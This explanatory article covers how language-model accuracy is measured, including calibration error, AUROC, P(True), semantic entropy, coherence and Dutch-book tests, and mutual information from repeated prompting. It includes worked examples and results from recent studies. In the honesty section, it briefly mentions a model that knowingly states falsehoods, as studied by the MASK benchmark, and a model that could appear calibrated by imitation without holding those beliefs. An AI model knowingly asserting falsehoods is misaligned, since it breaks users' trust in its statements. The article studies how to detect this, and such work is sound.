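# Measuring how accurate a language model's outputs are: calibration, proper scoring rules and mutual information

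## What is compared with what

A language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. When asked a factual question, it produces an answer, which may be right or wrong, and sometimes states how sure it is. Measuring the accuracy of these outputs means comparing them with the facts and expressing the result as a number. Three kinds of measure are common. Calibration error is the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score and log loss, score each probability against what happened, so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Mutual information is how much the outputs reduce uncertainty about the world. Calibration and scoring rules owe much to weather forecasting, where people have long compared the predicted chance of rain with whether it rained. Mutual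 information comes from the mathematical theory of communication.

All of these measures need the same kinds of data. The evaluator starts with a set of questions or ready-made claims, where a claim is a single statement that someone can mark true or false. The model produces an output for each one. Each output has a confidence, which is the probability that the model gives, or that an evaluator interprets it as giving, that the claim is true or the answer correct. Each also has an outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true or the answer correct and 0 if not. Someone has to establish the outcome without relying on what the model outputs.

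Confidence is separate from outcome, and a single output can have several confidences. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), each response has six self-assessments, one for each language of the verifying prompt. All six confidences share the same outcome, so the additional ones provide no more evidence of how accurate the responses are.

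A model's score also depends on the questions in the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, and most models scored lower although the models had not changed. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) note in *Truthful AI* that if a system states a falsehood on one input in a thousand, a test needs thousands of inputs to estimate that rate, and that the inputs have to resemble those the system will receive in use.

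### Truthfulness and honesty

An output can fail to match the world, or it can fail to match what the model itself takes to be true. Evans and colleagues keep these failures apart with three definitions, each of which holds for every statement $S$:

$$\text{truthful: the system states } S \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}$$
$$\text{honest: the system states } S \Rightarrow \text{it believes } S$$
$$\text{undeluded: the system believes } S \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}$$

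A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it says what it believes and its beliefs are true. Honesty alone is not enough. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest but wrong when it answers "Sydney". Answering "Canberra" to mislead someone would be dishonest, even though the answer is right. These definitions are strict, and in practice Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods.

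They prefer truthfulness as a standard for largely practical reasons. Checking truthfulness requires finding out whether $S$ is true, whereas checking honesty requires knowing what the model believes, and for many systems it is unclear what that would mean. An honesty standard also leaves a loophole, because if training rewards a false statement and punishes dishonesty, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) raises the first problem too, calling honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses as true.

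Honesty has the advantage that even an ignorant system can achieve it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an honest answer as the most probable one under the agent's own model of the world, however poor that model is. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty by obtaining a model's statement and its belief separately, mapping both onto the same proposition, and checking that the model holds the belief consistently. This design can catch a model that has accurate beliefs but knowingly outputs something false.

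Calibration error, proper scores and mutual information all measure truthfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with outcomes and not with its beliefs. "I am 60% sure" sounds like a report on an inner state, and it can be tested as one by checking whether the hedge fits how readily the model would contradict itself if asked again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty and argue that it is a more attainable goal than eliminating errors. Calibration instead measures whether 60% of such claims are true. Good calibration does not establish honesty, since, as Lin, Hilton and Evans note, a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person whose beliefs it does not share.

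### What a percentage correct leaves out

The obvious measure is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. It is easy to compute and easy to misread, because it treats silence as error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a striking case from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
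| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it also makes nearly three times as many errors. Of the questions each model attempted, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini got 24% right.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including no answer, earns 0. A model's expected score is the average of its possible scores, each weighted by its probability, which is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). If the model does not know someone's birthday and guesses a date, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so its expected score is 1/365, compared with exactly 0 for "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under this scoring, whatever the model believes, some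 guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Scoring only the attempted questions errs in the opposite direction, because a model that answers one SimpleQA question correctly and declines the other 4,325 gets 100%. As a compromise, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and counts refusals as zero. This can change which model comes first. In one edition of the ranking by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57% but came third on the net score, with 20 against 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In a later edition, Claude Fable 5.1 led on accuracy with 67%, while GPT-6 Astra led on the net score by one point, 44 to 43.

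A percentage also doesn't reflect how much the model said, which hardly matters for a quiz but matters a lot for an essay. If an answer contains ten claims and two are false, 20% of it is wrong. Adding thirty trivial claims such as "Paris is in France" lowers the figure to 5%, though both errors remain. Evans and colleagues warn that dividing falsehoods by claims creates an incentive to pad answers in this way. They also concede that a system that never states anything perfectly satisfies their definition of truthfulness, so a useful measure has to reward making claims as well as penalise making false ones.

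Finally, accuracy is calculated without using the model's confidence. A correct answer given with 51% confidence counts the same as one given with 99% confidence, and the same is true of wrong answers.

### Calibration, discrimination and informativeness

Checking a model's probabilities requires many claims. If a model gives 0.8 to one claim that turns out to be false, that doesn't prove the probability was wrong, since a fifth of the claims at 0.8 should be false. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it gives 0.8 are true. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with the statistician A. P. Dawid's example of a weather forecaster, who is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

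Calibration is a property of groups of claims, so a well-calibrated system can still be badly wrong about a single claim. Evans and colleagues imagine a system that assigns 90% probability to ten statements, nine clearly true and one clearly false. The system is perfectly calibrated, but it would badly mislead anyone who relied on the false statement.

That system lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence scores don't separate true claims from false ones. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gives 0.52 to every true claim and 0.51 to every false one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

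Informativeness is how much a reader learns from the output beyond what the reader already knew. The starting point is the base rate, the share of claims in the test set that are true. If the base rate is $p$, a reader who knows nothing else about a claim has an uncertainty that the entropy measures:

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If half the claims are true, $H$ is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 90% are true, it is about 0.47 bits, because "true" is already a good guess, and if all are true, it is zero. An informative output reduces this uncertainty.

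### Four example systems

An example with four invented forecasters illustrates the differences. Each forecaster gives a confidence for the same 1,000 claims, of which 500 are true, so the base rate is 0.5. The claims fall into two groups of 500, with 450 true and 50 false claims in group A, and 50 true and 450 false claims in group B.

| System | Confidence in group A | Confidence in group B | AUROC |
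|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Inverted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Calibrated assigns 0.9 to 500 claims, of which 450 are true, and 0.1 to another 500, of which 50 are true, so its probabilities match how often the claims are true. Constant is also calibrated, because it assigns 0.5 to every claim and half of the claims are true. Overconfident sorts the claims exactly as Calibrated does but assigns probabilities closer to 0 and 1. Inverted swaps Calibrated's two probabilities.

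The last column is the standard measure of discrimination. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a name that explains nothing to an outsider. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers a better way in. Draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one carries the higher confidence; AUROC is how often you win. A tie counts as half a win. If $W$ is the number of true–false pairs in which the true claim has the higher confidence, $T$ the number of ties, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ the numbers of true and false claims, then

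$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{W + T/2}{n_1 n_0}$$

Calibrated has 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. The true claim ranks higher when it is in group A and the false one is in group B, which happens in 450 × 450 = 202,500 pairs. The two claims tie when they are in the same group, which happens in 2 × 450 × 50 = 45,000 pairs. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (202,500 + 22,500) / 250,000 = 0.9. Overconfident ranks and ties the same pairs, so its AUROC is also 0.9. Inverted has as many ties, but the true claim ranks higher in only 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, so its AUROC is 0.1. Constant ties on every pair and gets 0.5, which is chance level.

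Measuring the area under the ROC curve directly gives the same answer. The curve plots the share of true claims above a threshold against the share of false claims above it, as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. Calibrated's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.9) to (1, 1), and the area beneath it is 0.9.

The way ties are counted can change a published figure, so it is worth checking. The pair-counting formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only strict wins. Taken literally, it would give Constant 0 instead of 0.5, and Calibrated 0.81. The treatment of ties hardly matters when confidences are finely graded. It can matter a lot when confidence is, for example, the share of a few repeated answers that agree, because only a few values are possible and ties are common.

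AUROC ignores the scale of the confidence numbers, as Overconfident's 0.9 shows. Any change that preserves their order leaves AUROC the same. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for this reason, to test whether the confidence that models report in words contains a usable signal even though it is often on the wrong scale. AUROC suits someone who plans to rescale the numbers afterwards, but a user who reads "99%" on a screen mostly needs the number itself to be accurate.

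An AUROC of 0.9 is also higher than real systems usually achieve. Yona and colleagues find that published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulate a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, it must also withhold 52% of its correct ones. This loss is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and falls below 5% only when AUROC is about 0.95 or higher. However, these figures depend on the shape of the simulated confidences as well as on AUROC. Calibrated has an AUROC of 0.9 but cannot reach a 5% error rate by withholding claims, because even in group A one claim in ten is false and it does not distinguish among the claims in that group. For this sort of reason, Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off between the error rate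 and the share of correct answers withheld.

Which of the four is the most truthful depends on what is measured and how a reader uses the confidences. Constant never asserts a falsehood, but readers learn nothing from it. Calibrated and Overconfident have the same AUROC. They also have the same accuracy if any confidence above 0.5 counts as "true", since both are then right on 900 claims. But a reader who trusts Overconfident expects 5 false claims in group A and gets 50. Inverted is the worst of the four for a reader who takes its confidences at face value, but a reader who has seen its track record can subtract each one from 1 and recover Calibrated exactly.

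The answer therefore depends on the reader. A reader who trusts the numbers as stated should prefer Calibrated. One who knows the track record and can correct for it would do equally well with Calibrated, Overconfident or Inverted. AUROC suits neither reader, because it scores Overconfident the same as Calibrated and puts Inverted at the opposite end of the scale.

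## Getting a probability out of a language model

The four example systems came with a confidence for every claim. A language model normally produces only text, so an evaluator has to extract a confidence from it. The common methods need different kinds of access to the model, and they can give very different confidences for the same answer.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | Token probabilities | None |
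| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few words |
| Agreement between samples | Text only | Several more answers |

Some methods need the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs a model on their own computers can read these, but most companies that sell access to frontier models don't provide them, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026). Yaldiz, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *TruthTorchLM*, call methods that need these probabilities "grey-box". "Black-box" methods use only the text, and "white-box" methods read the model's internal states.

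### The probability of the answer's tokens

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$,

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{l-1})$$

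The probability a language model assigns to a string is the probability that it writes exactly that string, not the probability that the answer is correct. It depends on the phrasing as well as the answer. Suppose a model asked for the capital of the UK writes "London" 50% of the time, "It's London" 30% of the time and "The capital is London" 15% of the time, and names another city the remaining 5% of the time. It names London 95% of the time, but no single string has a probability above 0.5.

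A longer answer tends to get a lower probability because its token probabilities are multiplied together, and each is at most 1. Taking their geometric mean removes this length penalty, but the probability is still split among different wordings of the same answer. Comparing the likelihood of a claim with that of a similarly worded false one cancels some of this effect. Multiple-choice questions avoid most of it because each option is a single letter. However, Li, He and Li note in *Beyond Calibration* (2026) that the letter with the highest probability may differ from the answer the model would write out.

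### Asking the model about its answer

P(True) turns the problem into a question with two possible replies. The evaluator shows the model the question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of the two replies:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

The division discards any probability the model gave to other tokens. The wording of the original answer matters much less, because the evaluator no longer needs the probability of that string. But the result depends on how well the model can check an answer, which is a different task from producing one.

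The simplest method is to ask the model for a number, such as the percentage chance that its answer is correct. This works with any model that can follow the instruction, but the numbers tend to be coarse. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, for probabilities on 960 yes/no questions, it gave only eight distinct values, and 70% of its responses were either 0.95 or 0.05.

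### Agreement and semantic entropy

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answers can vary. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 0.7. For multiple-choice questions a program can compare the letters, but for free text someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

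Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, summarises the whole spread of answers. The evaluator samples several answers and uses another language model to group those with the same meaning. If a share $p_g$ of the samples falls into group $g$, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$$

Suppose ten samples name the birthplace of a composer. Seven say Vienna in various wordings, two say Graz and one says Linz. Then

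$$H = -(0.7\log_2 0.7 + 0.2\log_2 0.2 + 0.1\log_2 0.1) \approx 1.16 \text{ bits}$$

If all ten samples were worded differently and the evaluator counted strings instead of meanings, the entropy would be $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits, mostly due to phrasing. If the three samples that didn't answer Vienna each named a different city, agreement on Vienna would still be 0.7, but the entropy over meanings would rise to 1.36 bits.

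Entropy describes the question, whereas agreement describes a particular answer. In the example, Vienna and Linz have agreements of 0.7 and 0.1 but share the same entropy. An entropy of 1.16 bits isn't a probability either. It can rank questions by uncertainty, which is all that AUROC needs, but a calibration check requires converting it to a probability first, using questions with known answers. (The original version also weights the groups by token probabilities, so Yaldiz and colleagues class it as grey-box. Counting samples, as above, needs only text.)

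Both measures assume that the frequency with which a model gives an answer equals its degree of belief in that answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) states this assumption explicitly. The two need not be equal. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, makes the samples agree more often although the model has learned nothing. An agreement of 0.7 therefore means little unless the temperature is known.

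### What reasoning does to token probabilities

Many recent models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost certainly answer 42, whether or not the arithmetic is right. The probability it gives 42 at that point therefore mostly measures how well the answer fits the reasoning.

If $r$ is a chain of thought and $a$ an answer, the probability that the model gives $a$ is an average over all the chains it might write:

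$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

The token probability is only the last factor, for the one chain the model wrote. If seven chains in ten lead to 42, and every chain makes its conclusion 99% likely, the token probability of 42 after one of those seven chains is 0.99, even though the model answers 42 only about 70% of the time. Sampling several answers, each with fresh reasoning, estimates the left-hand side.

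Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this explanation on models that answer questions about images. They took about 3,900 answers that also appeared in the model's reasoning, masked every mention of the answer in that reasoning, and recomputed its probability. They scored how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking the answer brought it back to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers didn't change, so a change in accuracy can't explain the recovery. On maths problems the test was less conclusive, because masking random tokens also did a lot of damage.

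This inflation can occur over many tokens. In the five models that *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examines, between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports that chain-of-thought prompts concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens as it writes its conclusion. Neither result alone shows overconfidence, since a model that has reasoned well should be more confident in its answer. Stronger evidence comes from Welch and colleagues, who found that the probability rose at nearly the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones.

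Agreement between samples mostly remained useful when the model reasoned first. Its ranking score rose from 0.35 to 0.68 on a set of visual maths problems, but fell from 0.53 to 0.26 on identifying breeds of cats and dogs, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy. Averaging the log probabilities of ten sampled answers was no substitute for counting agreement, because the samples can all have high probabilities but give different answers.

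The effect of longer reasoning on stated confidence is less clear. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that stated confidence rises with the length of the reasoning even if the answer is no more likely to be right. The argument assumes that the model commits to a hypothesis at the start and never abandons it, and that it states more confidence the more its reasoning supports that hypothesis. A model that catches its own mistakes violates the first assumption. Welch and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower confidence on every measure they tried, including a version of P(True). This doesn't refute the argument, because harder questions tend to produce longer reasoning and may also lower confidence. A proper test would vary the length of reasoning on the same questions.

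### Whether confidence tracks correctness

No method wins everywhere. Yaldiz and colleagues compared many of them on trivia questions and school maths problems, using two models from 2024. These are the AUROC values for three of the methods:

| Method | LLaMA-3 8B, trivia | LLaMA-3 8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
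| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

For GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence was the best of the three methods on trivia and the worst on maths. For individual claims in long biographies, all three scored between 0.65 and 0.72 with both models. An evaluator who picks a method by testing it on one kind of question can't assume it will work on another.

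In 2026, Matta and colleagues obtained much worse results for stated confidence. They asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model 1,500 questions from SimpleQA and sampled 16 answers to each. They measured calibration error as the root mean square of the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The error was 0.78 for stated confidence, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.25 for agreement. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.56, 0.60 and 0.83. Stated confidence was close to certainty whether the answer was right or wrong, so it was almost useless for telling the two apart. Agreement was far better, but an error of 0.25 is still large for a number used as a probability.

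SimpleQA is a hard test, and a model that is right more often would have a smaller gap at the same stated confidence. The low AUROC is a more serious problem, because no rescaling can fix it. Zhang and colleagues cite work on model internals suggesting that this happens because stated confidence tracks how committed the model is to its answer more than whether the answer is correct. Further training can improve or worsen this relationship.

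### Tests against the probability axioms

An evaluator can find some errors in a model's probabilities without knowing any outcomes. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because the two must add up to 1. Probabilities that satisfy all such constraints are called coherent.

Li and colleagues tested this with 160 texts, each of which has exactly one of three labels. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of opposite claims. They read Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities in two ways, and compared it with Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities instead of text:

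| System and method | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 |

Judged by its token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both the claim and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs. When it stated its probabilities instead, it tended to accept both. The same model can therefore look too reluctant or too willing to agree depending on how someone measures its confidence, so a published figure reflects the method as well as the model. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, when they should add up to 1 because exactly one label applies.

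These results are for Qwen with its reasoning switched off, and the test used only one wording for each kind of question. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. But negation is an easy case, and a model that passes that test may still give incoherent probabilities across larger sets of claims.

A more complete test imagines someone betting against the model. If a model's probabilities are incoherent, a bettor who treats them as prices can choose bets that make a profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. If $p_i$ is the stated probability of event $i$, $M_{ij}$ is 1 when event $i$ occurs in outcome $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the amount staked on event $i$,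 negative for a bet against it, the measure is

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\; \min_j\; \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing the bets. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third but come to 0.7833. Betting a third of a unit on each of the narrow ranges and a third against the wide one guarantees a profit of (0.8167 − 0.7833)/3, or about 0.011. Any coherent set of probabilities must also differ from the stated ones by at least this amount on some event.

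Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for probabilities about next-day stock returns. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores (the mean squared difference between probability and outcome) from 0.197 to 0.216. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, though some models may have seen the outcomes in training.

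Their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B show that coherence is fragile. Irrelevant remarks from the user could make incoherence about ten times as large. A remark that the user's gut feeling was 70% had one of the largest effects, and even a mention of having had coffee that morning increased incoherence significantly. Averaging five repeated answers barely helped, because 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Incoherence almost disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one prompt, but most users would ask them one at a time.

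Coherence tests can also mislead when a model gives nearly the same confidence to everything. Matta and colleagues used questions that need two facts, such as a country's capital and that city's mayor. Telling the model the first fact should make it at least as confident in the final answer. Stated confidence and P(True) rarely broke this rule, but only because they were almost always near 1. The confidences of the different answers to one question should also add up to at most 1, and both measures failed this test badly. The totals were off by more than 4 on average, so the model was nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

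Agreement between samples passes that test automatically, since the shares of the samples add up to 1. But it broke the two-fact rule on 31% of questions. Some of these violations may be noise, because an agreement rate from 16 samples has a standard error of up to 0.125. The rest could mean that the model's beliefs are incoherent or that its sampling frequencies don't reflect its beliefs. In either case, the rates aren't safe to combine as ordinary probabilities.

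### Repeated prompting and mutual information

The prompt "Name a city in the UK" has many correct answers. A model that can produce dozens of them may give a different one each time, and its semantic entropy will be as high as if it were guessing. Entropy alone can't distinguish a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from variety among valid answers (aleatoric uncertainty).

In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (NeurIPS 2024), Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues present a way to separate uncertainty due to a model's lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to a question having several correct answers. They ask the model a question, then ask it again in a prompt that gives the first answer as one answer to the question. The first answer should make little difference to the second if the model has learned the subject well, but otherwise the model may repeat the first answer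 because it is in the prompt.

Mutual information measures this dependence. If $Q(y_1, y_2)$ is the probability of getting $y_1$ and then $y_2$ by this procedure, and $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the separate distributions of the two answers, then

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2)\,\log_2 \frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q_1(y_1)\,Q_2(y_2)}$$

Suppose a model gives one of two answers, each half the time, so the entropy of its first answer is 1 bit. If the second answer is equally likely to be either one, whatever the first was, all four pairs have a probability of 0.25 and the mutual information between the answers is zero. If the second answer always copies the first, only two pairs occur, each with a probability of 0.5, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The entropy of a single answer is the same in both cases.

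To connect this with truth, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues assume that under the correct distribution $P$ the two answers are independent. The distance from the model's distribution to the correct one then splits into three parts:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = I + D(Q_1 \,\|\, P_1) + D(Q_2 \,\|\, P_2)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The distance must therefore be at least $I$, which the evaluator can estimate from the model alone. If the assumption holds, high mutual information shows that the model is far from the truth, but the model may also be far from the truth when mutual information is low, because the other two terms may be large and the method can't measure them.

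The assumption can easily fail. A model that has the relevant knowledge but tends not to repeat answers would output "Leeds" after "London" and "London" after "Leeds". The method would wrongly count this dependence between answers as ignorance.

Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues repeated a wrong answer up to 100 times in the prompt and compared its probability with that of the right answer. In their examples, the model behaved roughly as they expected. When the prompt repeatedly suggested Paris as the capital of the UK, London's share of the probability fell only from nearly 100% to about 96%. The harp's share as the national instrument of Ireland fell from 94% to almost zero when the prompt kept suggesting the uilleann pipes.

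Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues then used mutual information to decide which questions Gemini 1.0 Pro should decline to answer. On two large sets of mostly single-answer questions, it did about as well as semantic entropy, and both beat P(True) and the probability of the model's most likely answer. Mutual information did better than semantic entropy once they added 842 questions with many valid answers, of the form "Name a type of…". A threshold on semantic entropy rejected almost all the questions with varied answers, although the model nearly always answered them correctly. A threshold on mutual information let the model answer many more of them, with few mistakes. The researchers built this mixture to bring out the difference, so the gain on ordinary questions is likely to be smaller.

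More recent comparisons by Matta and colleagues, Welch and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues test simpler methods, such as agreement between samples, and none includes repeated prompting. The benchmarks they use hardly show the particular strength of repeated prompting, because most of the questions have a single correct answer.

### Consistent errors

Suppose a model always answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Its semantic entropy is zero because all its samples agree, and the mutual information is zero because showing it the answer "Sydney" doesn't change its response. A model that always answers correctly, with "Canberra", also scores zero on both measures.

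A better estimator or more samples would not help, because both methods use only the model's outputs, which would be the same if Sydney really were the capital. The mutual information is between one answer and the next, so the calculation uses no facts about Australia. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction from research on human judgement, where agreement with oneself measures reliability, not validity. Coherence does not guarantee accuracy either. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

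Detecting a consistent error requires outside information. Zhang and colleagues use a record of the model's past tasks, its stated confidence on each and whether it succeeded. For a new task, their method finds the 50 most similar past cases, with stated confidence counting toward similarity, and calculates the fraction that succeeded. It also shows the model cases from the record, asks for a revised confidence, and averages that with the success rate. In tests on four models, the method's AUROC matched or beat that of agreement among ten samples in 23 of 24 comparisons, while using only one full answer per task. However, the method needs tasks with verified outcomes, and it can lower the model's confidence in "Sydney" only if the record contains similar mistakes.

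## Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common way of expressing calibration as one number. An evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, sorts the claims into them by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its claims that are true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ claims, with average confidence $\bar c_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ of true claims,

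$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar c_b - \bar y_b\right|$$

With ten equal bins, all of Constant's claims fall in one bin, where the average confidence and the share of true claims are both 0.5, so the gap between them is 0. Calibrated's claims fall in two bins, and the gap is 0 in both. Overconfident assigns a confidence of 0.99 to claims of which 90% are true and 0.01 to claims of which 10% are true, so both gaps are 0.09. Inverted has a gap of 0.8 in both bins.

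| System | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.5 |
| Calibrated | 0 | 0.9 |
| Overconfident | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Inverted | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Constant ties with Calibrated because ECE doesn't measure how much a forecaster knows.

### Acting on a calibrated number

Calibration is valuable because a reader can act on a calibrated number without knowing anything else about the model. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) illustrate this with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is $p$, the expected loss is $0.1(1-p)$ with the umbrella and $0.9p$ without it, so it is worth carrying when $p$ is at least 0.1.

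This rule works with calibrated forecasts, even though nobody knows the true chance of rain. If the forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 10% of the days with a 10% forecast, so the average costs are the same as if every forecast were exactly right. Gopalan and Hu prove that this holds for any decision: someone whose only information is a calibrated forecast can do no better than treat it as correct. They also prove the converse, that a forecast must be calibrated if treating it as correct is best for every decision.

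Suppose a reader gains 1 point by relying on a true claim and loses 19 by relying on a false one, so that relying on a claim is worthwhile only if its probability of being true is above 0.95. A reader who trusts Overconfident relies on all 500 claims in group A, gains 450 points from the true ones and loses 950 on the 50 false ones, for a net loss of 500. A reader who trusts Calibrated sees 0.9, relies on none of the claims and loses nothing. If the loss from a false claim is only 4 points, the threshold drops to 0.8, and the reader who trusts Calibrated relies on all 500 claims and gains 450 − 200 = 250 points. A reader who trusts Constant sees 0.5 in both cases, so they never rely on a claim and neither gain nor lose points.

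If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a reader who takes the stated probabilities at face value loses at most twice the ECE per claim, compared with someone who makes the best possible use of them. For Overconfident, this limit is 0.18.

Calibration is averaged over the claims in a test, so a model can be calibrated overall but not on a particular topic. For example, suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to every answer, and half the questions are about geography and half about medicine. If 95% of the geography answers and 65% of the medical answers are correct, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but 0.8 is too high for someone who asks it only medical questions. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which the model must also be calibrated within each of a chosen collection of subgroups.

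### Error from chance alone

An evaluator never sees the true frequencies, only a sample. Suppose a bin contains ten claims, each with a confidence of 0.5 and a true probability of 0.5. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but exactly five of the ten claims will be true only about a quarter of the time. If $K$ is the number of true claims, the expected gap is

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{K}{10} - \frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{1}{10}\cdot 5\binom{10}{5}\frac{1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.12$$

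All of this comes from chance. It falls to about 0.04 with 100 claims in the bin and 0.013 with 1,000, so halving it takes four times as many claims.

Chance errors in different bins don't cancel, because the formula takes the absolute value of each gap. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spreads 100 claims evenly over ten bins, with confidences at the midpoints, its expected ECE is about 0.10, which is higher than the 0.09 that Overconfident would get on a very large test. The bias is smaller when the real gap in a bin is large, because chance then shrinks the gap about as often as it enlarges it. Small tests therefore understate the difference between badly and well calibrated models. One remedy is to simulate outcomes from the model's own confidences many times and see what ECE a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same number of claims.

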